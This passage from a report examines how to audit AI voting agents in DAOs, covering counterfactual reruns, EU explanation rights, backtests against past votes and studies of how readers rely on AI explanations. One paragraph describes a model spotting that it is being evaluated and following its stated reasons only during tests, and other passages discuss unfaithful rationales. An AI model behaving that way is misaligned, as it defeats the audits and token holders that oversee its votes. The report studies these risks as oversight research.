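Jansen and Verdot would also let a DAO discount scores far from the average, to limit manipulation. This could discount the score of the best-informed participant. If nine agents score a budget at 70 and a tenth gives it 10 because it found a salary counted twice, the tenth score is three standard deviations below the mean and would probably be discounted.

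Most of the plan is still a proposal. It has three stages. First, people score proposals themselves. Next, AI agents representing different groups score them, but people still decide. Finally, the agents' totals become the decision. Jansen and Verdot tested the method only on past votes, using three OpenAI models to judge 102 proposals that a group called PowerDAO had decided between December 2023 and September 2025. GPT-4-mini matched PowerDAO's decision in 66.7% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 54.9% and GPT-5 in about 52%.

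PowerDAO had approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so approving everything would have matched its decisions 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Jansen and Verdot also calculated a penalty for each model's disagreements, counting approval of a proposal PowerDAO had refused ten times as heavily as refusal of one it had approved. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty of the models, at 76, but rejecting every proposal would have resulted in a penalty of only 70. The comparison covered only final decisions, so it doesn't show whether the scores, or any reasons for them, were faithful.

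### Changing the facts and running the agent again

A counterfactual test can examine the reasons behind a score or a vote. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should evaluate a language model for self-consistency by comparing its answers to related inputs instead of judging each answer alone. The paper reports no new experiments but describes how to apply the idea to a range of problems, including unfaithful chains of thought.

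The tester notes which factors the model named as decisive, changes those factors in the prompt, and runs the model again. The pair of answers scores 0 if the model's reasoning explains how the answers differ and −1 if it does not. Unlike a hint test, this test checks the causes the model named.

Pres and colleagues also describe changing details of a chatbot user's background while keeping the question the same. If the background is irrelevant, the answers should not change in any predictable way. An auditor could similarly change details about the author of a funding proposal while keeping the proposal the same.

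### An invented audit

Suppose an agent that can vote only yes or no rejects a software grant and gives the reason that the budget lacks milestones. An auditor obtains the prompt, the input and access to the same model. She runs the unaltered proposal 50 times to see how much the vote varies by chance, and the agent votes yes 4 times. She then adds milestones to the budget and runs that version 50 times. Finally, she restores the original budget, replaces the unknown proposer's name with that of a famous firm, and runs it another 50 times.

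The table shows four possible results, to compare with the 4 yes votes for the unaltered proposal.

| Yes votes with milestones added | Yes votes with the name swapped | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 50 | 5 of 50 | The missing milestones mattered, and the name had no visible effect |
| 38 of 50 | 22 of 50 | Both mattered, so the rationale was true but incomplete |
| 6 of 50 | 22 of 50 | The name mattered, and the milestones had little or no effect |
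| 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 | Something else decided the vote, or a second objection was enough by itself |

A rise from 4 yes votes to 6 could easily be chance, but it would not rule out an effect from the milestones. With 50 runs of each version, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 percentage points fewer yes votes to 16 points more. A rise from 4 to 38 would leave much less doubt, because the plausible range would be about 54 to 82 points more. If the count rose to 14, the milestones probably had some influence, but the agent would still have rejected most of the improved versions, so the rationale would have exaggerated their importance.

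If the agent voted yes in 22 of the unaltered runs, its original no was close to a coin toss, and a count of 26 with milestones would be little evidence about the stated reason. The principal would have learned that a second run might well have approved the grant, which is more useful to know.

The auditor also has to rule out side effects of her edits. Adding milestones makes a proposal longer and more professional, so she should also test a version with an equally long addition on another subject, such as the history of the software. If that version also gets 38 yes votes, the agent is responding to length or polish. The famous name carries information about past work, which principals may want the agent to consider. Swapping the name can show that it influenced the vote, but the principals have to decide whether that influence was improper.

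If the rationale lists several overlapping objections, the auditor can correct all of them together, check that the vote changes, and then put them back one at a time.

This audit takes 200 runs, including those for the extra version that controls for length. At an assumed 5 cents per run, it would cost $10, or $30 for a three-model system like Cybergov's. The auditor's time would cost more, because each altered proposal has to be realistic.

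Small effects take more runs to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated influences of about 4 percentage points on loan decisions. If an agent approves about half of proposals, an auditor would need roughly 2,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. She would do better to spread those runs over many proposals than to repeat one proposal thousands of times. If she tests many features at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 swaps that have no effect will appear to matter, so she should repeat any positive result with fresh runs.

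An agent might also recognize the test. A model does not remember earlier runs unless its operator gives it a memory, but it could notice that a firm does not exist or that voting on the proposal closed months ago. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their plan to train a model to be consistent across many situations may give it a stable picture of itself, which could help it tell when someone is evaluating it. It could then follow its stated reasons only during tests. They expect deception to become harder to sustain as tests grow more varied, and think that a model trained to describe itself accurately might simply report its intent, though the latter depends on the training having worked.

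The operator can recognize an audit more easily than the model can, and could secretly give the auditor a prompt that produces better behavior. The auditor can avoid this by running the model herself, using the inputs and code version that match the hashes the operator recorded with the vote.

Pres and colleagues want developers to use such tests in training as well as in audits. Training could change a model's explanations to fit its behaviour, or the reverse. Changing the behaviour might be more useful for voting agents, since a DAO could approve a stated policy and then expect the votes to follow it. But an agent that abstains on everything will also pass every name swap, and Pres and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful. They also cite research in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

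### A legal duty to explain

An operator can refuse to publish scores or cooperate with an auditor unless someone has the power to require it. European data protection law gives people that power over some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that later referred the case, the firm also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted its assessment.

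Another Austrian court had already found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, nevertheless accepted that the firm had explained enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and the court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to explain to her.

The Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, because a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. If the Austrian court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the firm would have to explain the difference.

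An expert working for the Austrian court recommended giving CK the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as a general requirement. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible so that people can understand a decision and contest it.

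By the same reasoning, a rejected applicant would learn nothing from a file of a language model's billions of parameters. She could follow the weighted sum in QOC, but she would still need to know why the agent gave her budget a 20.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell her that she would have passed with two more years at her address. She could understand that without mathematics, and an expert with access to the system could test it. A firm with a fixed formula can calculate such statements exactly. The operator of a language model would have to rerun the model many times, as in the audit above, because the model's prediction of what would change its vote may be as unfaithful as any other explanation it gives.

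Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from revealing more. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out applying an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. DAOs and fund managers' clients could copy this procedure. An operator who feared that proposers would exploit a public prompt could show the prompt to an independent auditor, who would report only whether the published reasons fit the votes.

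The ruling itself would not normally apply to a treasury vote. It covers decisions about an individual that a company bases solely on automated processing of their personal data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most treasury proposals concern a project or a firm, and a voting agent is usually one voter among many. The right also belongs to the person the decision affects, so a token holder whose voting power the agent used would have no claim under it, even if the applicant did.

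The position could be different if a DAO let an agent decide by itself whether to award grants to named individuals based on their work histories. An agent that only scored the applicants might be covered too, since Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though the phone company made the final decision.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which does not require the decision to be fully automated. *Article 86*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lets people ask whoever used the AI system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only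 where no other EU law already provides it.

Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, lists the areas Annex III covers, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Treasury spending and shareholder votes are not among them. The heading on democratic processes appears to be aimed at public elections and referendums, not DAO votes. Even if it did cover them, Article 86 would still require a decision that affects a particular person. Article 86 also excludes the systems listed for critical infrastructure.

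It is unclear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the general date of application, 2 August 2026, but postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the amendment does not name it, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Someone who asked for an explanation today might therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

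The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the exemption extends to Article 86, some people may have no right to an explanation even after December 2027.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning about CK should also guide Article 86. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request and to give reasons if they refuse. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognize a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. That would connect the explanation to a possible consequence, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

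### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who needs access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | The vote follows from the scores and weights | Why the model gave each score | Nobody outside the operator |
| Counterfactual audit | Changing a particular fact changes the vote, and by how much | Small effects and facts that nobody tests | An auditor, who needs the same model version, prompt and inputs |
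| Legal duty to explain | The operator owes an explanation of what it actually did | Whether the explanation is true, unless somebody checks | The operator, plus an authority or its expert in a dispute |

Published scores would make an audit more sensitive. Suppose adding milestones raises the agent's feasibility score from 40 to about 65 in nearly every run, but the agent still votes no because the price is too high. An auditor would see no effect of the milestones in the votes, but could detect one in the scores with far fewer than 50 runs.

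An auditor still needs permission to run a closed or private system. The law gives token holders no right to such an audit of a treasury vote, so a DAO would have to write that right into the terms on which it lends voting power. The terms could require the operator to keep the model version and inputs for a year, let an auditor rerun any vote, and return the tokens if it refused.

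## Checking AI votes against past outcomes and their owners' wishes

A token holder who has no right to rerun a voting agent can still judge its votes. If the agent keeps voting as she would want, it matters less to her whether the stated reasons produced the votes. Researchers have compared agents' votes with the results that human voters reached on the same proposals, and with the answers that an agent's owner gave before the agent voted.

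### An agent that voted on 3,383 old proposals

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran a voting agent on 3,383 proposals that eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum, had already decided. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, software collected the text and options, the forum comments and their tone, how the voting progressed, and changes in the token's price and in the money deposited with the project. It also looked up similar earlier proposals and what happened after them.

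The prompt instructed the model to choose the one option that would do most for the organization's long-term growth, and to assume its choice could change the result. The model returned an option and a justification. The prompt also specified much of the justification's content, including lessons from earlier proposals and counts of positive and negative forum comments.

Capponi and colleagues measured agreement with human voters by tokens and by headcount. For a given proposal, let w(i) be the voting power that voter i used, and let m(i) be 1 if she chose the same option as the agent and 0 if she did not. Then:

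Token alignment = Σ w(i) × m(i) ÷ Σ w(i)

Headcount alignment = Σ m(i) ÷ number of voters

Suppose five people vote on a grant:

| Voter | Tokens | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | For |
| 2 | 50 | For |
| 3 | 150 | Against |
| 4 | 100 | Against |
| 5 | 100 | Against |

The grant passes by 650 tokens to 350. If the agent voted against it, its token alignment is 350 ÷ 1,000, or 35%, and its headcount alignment is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. If it voted in favour, the figures are 65% and 40%.

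The agent averaged 91% on both measures across all the proposals. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, while people who had voted at least five times chose the winning option 76.6% of the time on average. But these two figures cover different sets of votes, because the agent voted on every proposal and people chose when to vote. A minority of proposals with many voters also supplied much of the human record (the mean was 1,143 voters per proposal and the median was 145). In another of the paper's comparisons, mean alignment was 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for people.

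Most of the results were also easy to predict. On half of the proposals, the winning option received about 99% of the voting power or more. The agent matched the result on 99.1% of the 2,553 yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, but on only 63.7% of the 398 that did not. A script that approved every change might have done about as well on the first group. Capponi and colleagues don't report how such a script would have scored, but approving every change beat Jansen and Verdot's models on PowerDAO's proposals.

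The agent did much worse on contested votes, where one more delegate is most likely to change the result. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, it matched the result 54.2% of the time, compared with about 94% on the rest.

In contested votes, an average of 37.4% of the voting power backed the official winner, while 45.3% backed the agent's choice. This could not happen if the option with the most tokens always won. Either some results depended on something else, such as a quorum that the leading option failed to reach, or the voting data are incomplete. Some of the agent's apparent errors may therefore have been votes for the more popular option.

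### Did the agent already know the results?

The 92.5% figure comes from a run in which the agent could see how the voting had gone. According to the paper's appendix, its inputs included how often each option led in each quarter of the voting period. The formulas for several other inputs used the winner's final total or the votes cast for the winner. The agent could have scored almost perfectly by naming whichever option led at the end.

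Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent with only the information available at the start of each vote, before there were tallies or ongoing discussion to read. Its choice changed on only 134 proposals, and its agreement with the results fell slightly, to 91.7%. So it hardly needed the tallies, probably because most results were lopsided.

Some results may still have leaked into this second run through gpt-4o-mini's training data, because DAO votes and their results are public. Taking the tallies out of the prompt would not remove what the model learned in training. A cleaner test would use only proposals that DAOs voted on after the model's training ended, or have the agent publish its votes before polls closed.

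### What a match with the majority leaves open

Even in a clean test, a high score would show only that the agent can predict how people will vote. If voters approved a wasteful grant, an agent that opposed it would score lower even though it was right. In the example with five voters, one person's 600 tokens decided the outcome, so matching the result would mean agreeing with that person.

Capponi and colleagues tried to judge the agent's votes by how prices moved around each decision. On yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the agent's choices and 45.7% of the DAOs' actual decisions. They conclude that the agent's votes are economically valid, but the two figures could hardly differ, because the agent and the DAOs chose the same option on nearly all of these proposals. When they disagreed, the price reflected the DAO's decision, so the effect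 of the agent's choice is unknown. The paper's summary gives a range of 46% to 52% for the agent, which leaves out its lowest result, 32% on multiple-choice proposals that called for no change.

Matching votes are even weaker evidence about the agent's reasons. Capponi and colleagues did not test the justifications, but their two runs allow a rough counterfactual test of one kind of reason. The prompt told the agent to cite forum sentiment, yet removing the discussion and the tallies together changed only 4% of its votes. It would have been wrong to justify the other 96% as depending on forum support. The output format also put the chosen option before the justification, so the justification may have come too late to affect the choice.

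### Agents that learn one person's wishes

An agent that votes with the majority is of little use to a token holder who usually disagrees with the majority. Buterin proposed personal agents that would follow their owners' wishes. He argued that people lack the time to take part in thousands of decisions across many subjects, and that ordinary delegation, the usual alternative, concentrates power in too few hands. For decisions that involve confidential information, he suggested cryptography that lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their data. Outsiders could not check an agent's reasons against secret inputs, but its owner could still compare its vote with her own opinion if she could see the vote.

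NEAR, another blockchain, planned to reach personal agents in stages. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three products:

- A dashboard that evaluates proposals, due in the last quarter of 2025.
- An agent that votes as a delegate, due in the first quarter of 2026.
- An agent that admits and removes members of groups such as committees, due in the second quarter of 2026.

The delegate would base its votes on the dashboard's evaluations, which at first would cover clarity, completeness, use of the proposal template and fit with NEAR's priorities. These criteria are the same for every token holder, so the first version would not represent anyone's personal wishes. Possible upgrades would let people follow its votes and reasoning, rate its votes, and make their own copy that learns from their private data.

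The team released an early version of the dashboard, and a reply in the same thread urged the team to limit any agent's voting power. House of Stake, NEAR's system for token-holder votes, announced a partnership with Stanford OpenLab to develop prototype agents that people would oversee. The voting agent is not known to have launched.

### Thirty students and a hidden test

A class at Stanford's business school tested how well personal agents learn their owners' wishes. The instructor described the test in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the class would use their votes to test their agents. Each student then talked to an agent about how she wanted it to vote, and the system put her answers into the agent's prompt. The agents, which ran on Claude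 Haiku 4.5, voted on the same proposals and gave their reasoning with each vote.

On average, the agents matched their owners' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Choosing the class's more popular answer on each proposal would also have beaten a coin toss and might have beaten the agents, but the account does not include that method's match rate.

Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores among 30 agents would happen only about 3% of the time. So those two agents were probably better than average at predicting their owners' views, or had owners whose views were more predictable.

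Both owners had pushed their agents to find out what the agents didn't yet know about them. One noticed after about 20 questions that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already explained, so she asked it for ten questions it expected her to find hard. The other told his agent to challenge his answers, and responded to its summaries of what he believed. A third student let his agent choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they had not discussed. The agent inferred that he wanted transparency without restrictions, a principle he had never stated but recognized as his own.

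In these cases, the agents' explanations were useful because the students saw them before the vote and could correct them. The account does not describe anyone rewriting instructions after reading an agent's reasons for a vote in the hidden test. The class also did not measure trust.

The following week, the students watched their agents bargain over three of the most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes. Owners could read their agents' reasoning on a private screen but could not intervene. One agent voted against all its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason, so the owner could not work out what had gone wrong. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. She suspected she had not given it enough to defend her position under pressure, and concluded that an agent needs to know how strongly its owner holds a view.

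Both students already had opinions on the proposals, so they could recognize a wrong vote without reading an explanation. But they needed the explanation to find out what to fix.

The rules of the exercise could also make an agent's vote contradict its reasoning. Once an agent accepted a deal, the program enforced the promised vote, whatever the agent wrote later. An owner might have read a sincere argument for voting no beside a vote of yes. Both records would have been authentic, but she would have needed the record of the deal to understand why they conflicted.

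### Owners who have no view, or do not look

The students could check their agents' votes because they had already considered ten proposals and decided how to vote on each, which is the work a voting agent is supposed to save. An owner who hasn't read a proposal may notice that a vote looks odd, but she can't tell whether she would have voted the same way after reading it. Even people in the class were often unsure what they thought. Claude sometimes suggested a principle that felt right to them, but at other times they felt they were letting it think for them.

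Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe a related problem in a public trial of Habermolt, a platform they built during a 2026 fellowship in cooperative AI. Each agent interviews its owner and joins online discussions where it is confident it can represent her. The agents propose statements that the group might agree on and rank them to choose a winner. Owners can later edit what their agents said, and the platform then recalculates the result.

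Low and Duys at first treated these corrections as an afterthought, but came to think they mattered most. Getting owners to return was at least as hard as learning their views or combining them fairly. They suspect that people don't bother to check an agent if the discussion won't change anything. If they are right, a vote on real money should lead more owners to check, though each small token holder may still feel that her agent's vote makes no difference.

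They also warn that the interview can shape the opinion it is meant to record. A parent considering a social media ban for children under 15 might lean towards it if her agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If she later approves of the agent's position, she may only be agreeing with an opinion its questions helped to create.

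Some token holders on NEAR seem not to check whether their delegates vote, although counting a delegate's votes takes only minutes, much less time than judging them. Using data up to 23 March 2026, House of Stake reported that some delegates had gathered substantial voting power while abstaining or taking little part in votes. Delegation mostly followed existing relationships.

Long use of an agent could make its owner less able to judge it. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) warns of "political deskilling", in which people who trust their agents stop trying to understand what they are voting for. The thesis does not measure this risk. If deskilling happens, owners will gradually lose the opinions they need to check their agents' votes.

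The thesis also shows why AI votes would still need checking. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. The models predicted other choices correctly about 70% to 77% of the time, and were more accurate for people who described themselves as younger, liberal or college-educated. Agents built this way would make more mistakes for everyone else, and an average score for all users would not show the difference.

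### Checking a sample of votes

An owner can keep some control without studying every proposal. She could pick a few at random each month, decide how she would vote, and only then look at her agent's vote and rationale. This would also give her some practice thinking about the issues.

Suppose an owner's agent votes against her wishes 10% of the time. If she checks 10 of its votes at random, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one such vote (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If she checks 20, the chance is 88%. If she checks 20 and finds none, she can be fairly confident only that the agent votes against her wishes less than about 14% of the time.

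An owner who checks votes at random spends most of her time on votes that the agent got right. Low and Duys tried a more selective method, emailing each owner the position that her agent predicted she was most likely to dispute. Suppose an agent gets 10 of its 100 votes wrong and flags 10 votes for review, 4 of which are wrong. An owner who read 10 random votes instead of the flagged ones would find one error on average.

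However, an agent that has confidently misunderstood its owner will not flag the votes affected by the misunderstanding, so the owner also needs to check some votes at random. She should keep the two sets of results separate, because 4 errors among 10 flagged votes do not mean that the agent is wrong 40% of the time.

Neither method reliably catches a rare but costly mistake. If an agent votes well on 199 small grants and badly on one that would empty the treasury, a random sample of 20 votes has a 10% chance of including the bad one. The owner would do better to review every vote on grants above a certain sum, preferably before the agent casts it.

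When an owner finds a wrong vote, the rationale may help her correct her personal agent. Suppose the agent opposed a grant and explained that its owner wanted to save money, when she cares more about attracting developers. Because the agent is hers, she can correct its instructions without anyone's permission and rerun the vote to see whether it changes.

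## Experiments on how people judge decisions that come with reasons

An owner who reads her agent's rationale before forming an opinion may adopt the agent's opinion. The Stanford students avoided this because they voted before their agents did. Reasons can make people more willing to accept a decision, and they can help people notice that a decision is wrong, but only the second effect improves oversight. If token holders complain less after an agent starts publishing rationales, its votes may have improved, or the holders may have stopped looking for mistakes.

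### Reasons that make decisions easier to accept

Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, sent each of the 100 US senators two letters, one from a constituent who supported immigration reform and one from a constituent who opposed it, during a Congress that had failed to pass the reform. Senators were as willing to tell opponents of the reform how they had voted as they were to tell supporters, but they adjusted the rest of the reply. Senators who had voted for the reform would tell opponents about their support for border security, while those who had voted against it would tell supporters about their efforts to reunite families.

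The researchers then randomly assigned members of the public to read some of these replies. Readers were more likely to support a senator whose reply included such tailored examples than one who only explained the vote. They also often misreported how the senator had voted, even though the reply stated it. A language model could write a different explanation for every token holder at almost no cost, so it matters that an operator publishes the same rationale for everybody.

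Longer arguments may add little. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with eight Democratic state legislators who sent real letters to their constituents. In the larger of two experiments, seven legislators sent each constituent one of three letters at random. One letter took no position on policy, one took a position with a brief, general justification, and one argued for the same position at length. On a state pension plan, for example, the brief letter said little more than that the plan would help residents. The long letter pointed out that the existing fund for public workers was solvent and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings.

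The legislators wrote only about positions that the constituent did not already share. A telephone survey a week later, which did not mention the experiment, measured opinions on a scale from 0 (disagrees with the legislator) to 1 (agrees). The brief letters moved opinion towards the legislator by 0.039 and the long ones by 0.022, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Constituents who had disagreed with the position did not think less of the legislator after either letter.

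About 40% of those asked did not remember receiving a letter, so many may never have read the long arguments. Token holders skip rationales too, which makes the result more relevant to them. But constituents may be more willing to defer to a legislator they know than token holders are to defer to a language model.

Reasons seem to affect how people see the procedure behind a decision. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept a procedure when decision-makers who had met behind closed doors carefully explained the result afterwards. Opening the whole debate to the public increased acceptance more than this only when the debate was respectful and rational. The published version, *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, describes experiments with written scenarios about decisions in schools and calls it naive to think that openness simply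 increases legitimacy.

*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) extends this argument to public decisions made with AI. It recalls a comedy sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details and reports only that "Computer says no". Showing the claimant an incomprehensible algorithm would not help. The paper concludes that authorities should justify such decisions and name who is accountable for them, but should not generally open the whole process to the public.

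The paper reports no experiment, and its aim is perceived legitimacy, meaning that the public sees a decision as worth accepting. A plausible but false rationale could achieve this aim. A DAO that wants to catch bad votes has more reason to publish the prompts and inputs.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers give participants advice they know to be right or wrong. Some participants see only the advice, and others also see an explanation. The researchers then count how often each group follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice (overreliance). Explanations help if the participants who see them follow wrong advice less often, without a similar drop in how often they follow right advice.

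Suppose an agent casts 100 votes, of which 80 serve its owner and 20 do not. Without reasons, the owner accepts 70% of the good votes and 50% of the bad ones. With reasons, both rates rise by 15 percentage points.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Good votes she accepts | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Bad votes she accepts | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| All votes she accepts | 66 | 81 |
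| Bad votes she catches | 10 | 7 |
| Votes she judges correctly | 66 | 75 |

A survey would show that she trusts her agent more. She would also judge more votes correctly, because most of the votes she now accepts are good. But she would catch three fewer bad votes, and if one of those empties the treasury, the extra correct judgements will not make up for the loss. Experiments therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

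Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested how people use AI advice that comes with reasons, before language models were in wide use. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice and showed how confident it was. People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly with this help, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its advice. The highlighting tended to help people when the system was right and mislead them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

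### Explanations from language models

Language models give fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and maths problems too difficult for the participants to solve, so that they would have to rely on the explanation. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system's advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's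 verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could open the evidence with one click.

The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw one that supported the advice.

| Experiment | Followed right advice, without and with an explanation | Followed wrong advice, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% and 78.2% | 78.2% and 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4% and 74.0% | 54.2% and 58.0% |
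| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% and 74.6% | 60.0% and 62.3% |
| *Show me the evidence* | 72.8% and 76.1% | 35.5% and 39.5% |

Explanations did not lead people to reject more wrong advice in any of the four experiments. The evidence that explanations made overreliance worse is weaker, because the increases in following wrong advice were small and, in the used-car and fact-checking experiments, could be due to chance. In three of the four experiments, explanations increased how often people followed right advice more than how often they followed wrong advice, so the harm in the invented example is possible but not certain. How often people followed advice also depended heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

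Explanations also made people less likely to investigate further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people were likely to ask a follow-up question in 65.3% of cases, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation. Bovens's definition of accountability includes questioning, so a rationale that satisfies readers may lead them to skip the questioning it was supposed to prepare them for. In the fact-checking experiment, the share of people who opened all the evidence fell from 83% without an explanation to between 55% and 57% with one.

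People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes in 83% of cases for one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the answer was fixed, and in 56.5% of cases for the chain of thought that the answering model had produced. A principal who prefers the clearer text may therefore prefer the one with no connection to the decision.

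Readers overlook some kinds of flaw more than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI system's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. The researchers had introduced errors into some of the texts. People reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of those that were sound.

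Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that AI systems produced without tampering. In the hint tests, the usual failure was also to omit what had changed the answer. Park's participants could compare the reasoning with a picture and a description of the situation. A token holder has no similar evidence to reveal a hidden preference for a famous team, so she would probably do worse than 39.4%.

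### Formats that helped, and some that did not

Links to sources did help. When Theta gave sources but no explanation, people followed 68.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 78.2% when it gave neither, and they also followed slightly more of its right answers. When it gave both, they followed 76.9% of its wrong answers. Most participants, 189 of 308, never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

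A voting agent could use this by linking each objection to the budget line it concerns and keeping its own commentary short. Cybergov's models could not have pointed to specific budget lines when the budget was in a linked document.

Explanations that argue both for and against the AI's answer are also promising. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw them accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

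The evidence from debates is stronger. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. People chose an answer, read the debate and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

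*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. An adviser that shared a person's existing view barely raised accuracy, from 60.0% to 61.3%. A personal voting agent resembles that adviser because it is meant to share its owner's views. She is unlikely to learn from its rationale that she is mistaken unless she asks it for the opposing case.

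However, 57.6% is not far above chance, and each debate had one true side. Many treasury votes depend on how much risk to accept, which may have no correct answer even when a reader weighs both cases well. Presenting opposing arguments also does not make a rationale faithful.

Showing several opinions from one system can lead people to rely on it too much. Mishra's system valued each car separately from its photographs and its specifications, then combined the two valuations. The researchers arranged the examples so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the valuations agreed. People who saw the valuations agree followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. Token holders could likewise rely too much on Cybergov when its three rationales agree.

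Stating an AI system's certainty helps people judge its verdicts only if that certainty indicates how likely the system is to be right. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 62.6% of the AI system's verdicts when its certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was lower. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy, so this extra caution did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Written explanations of the uncertainty did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

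Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", lowered the odds that Park's participants would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. An operator can tell a model to leave such words out. Contradictions are harder to handle. People followed 69.7% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is a rough estimate because only three explanations contained contradictions, but an operator who edits out the contradictions may remove a useful warning without improving any votes.

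### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

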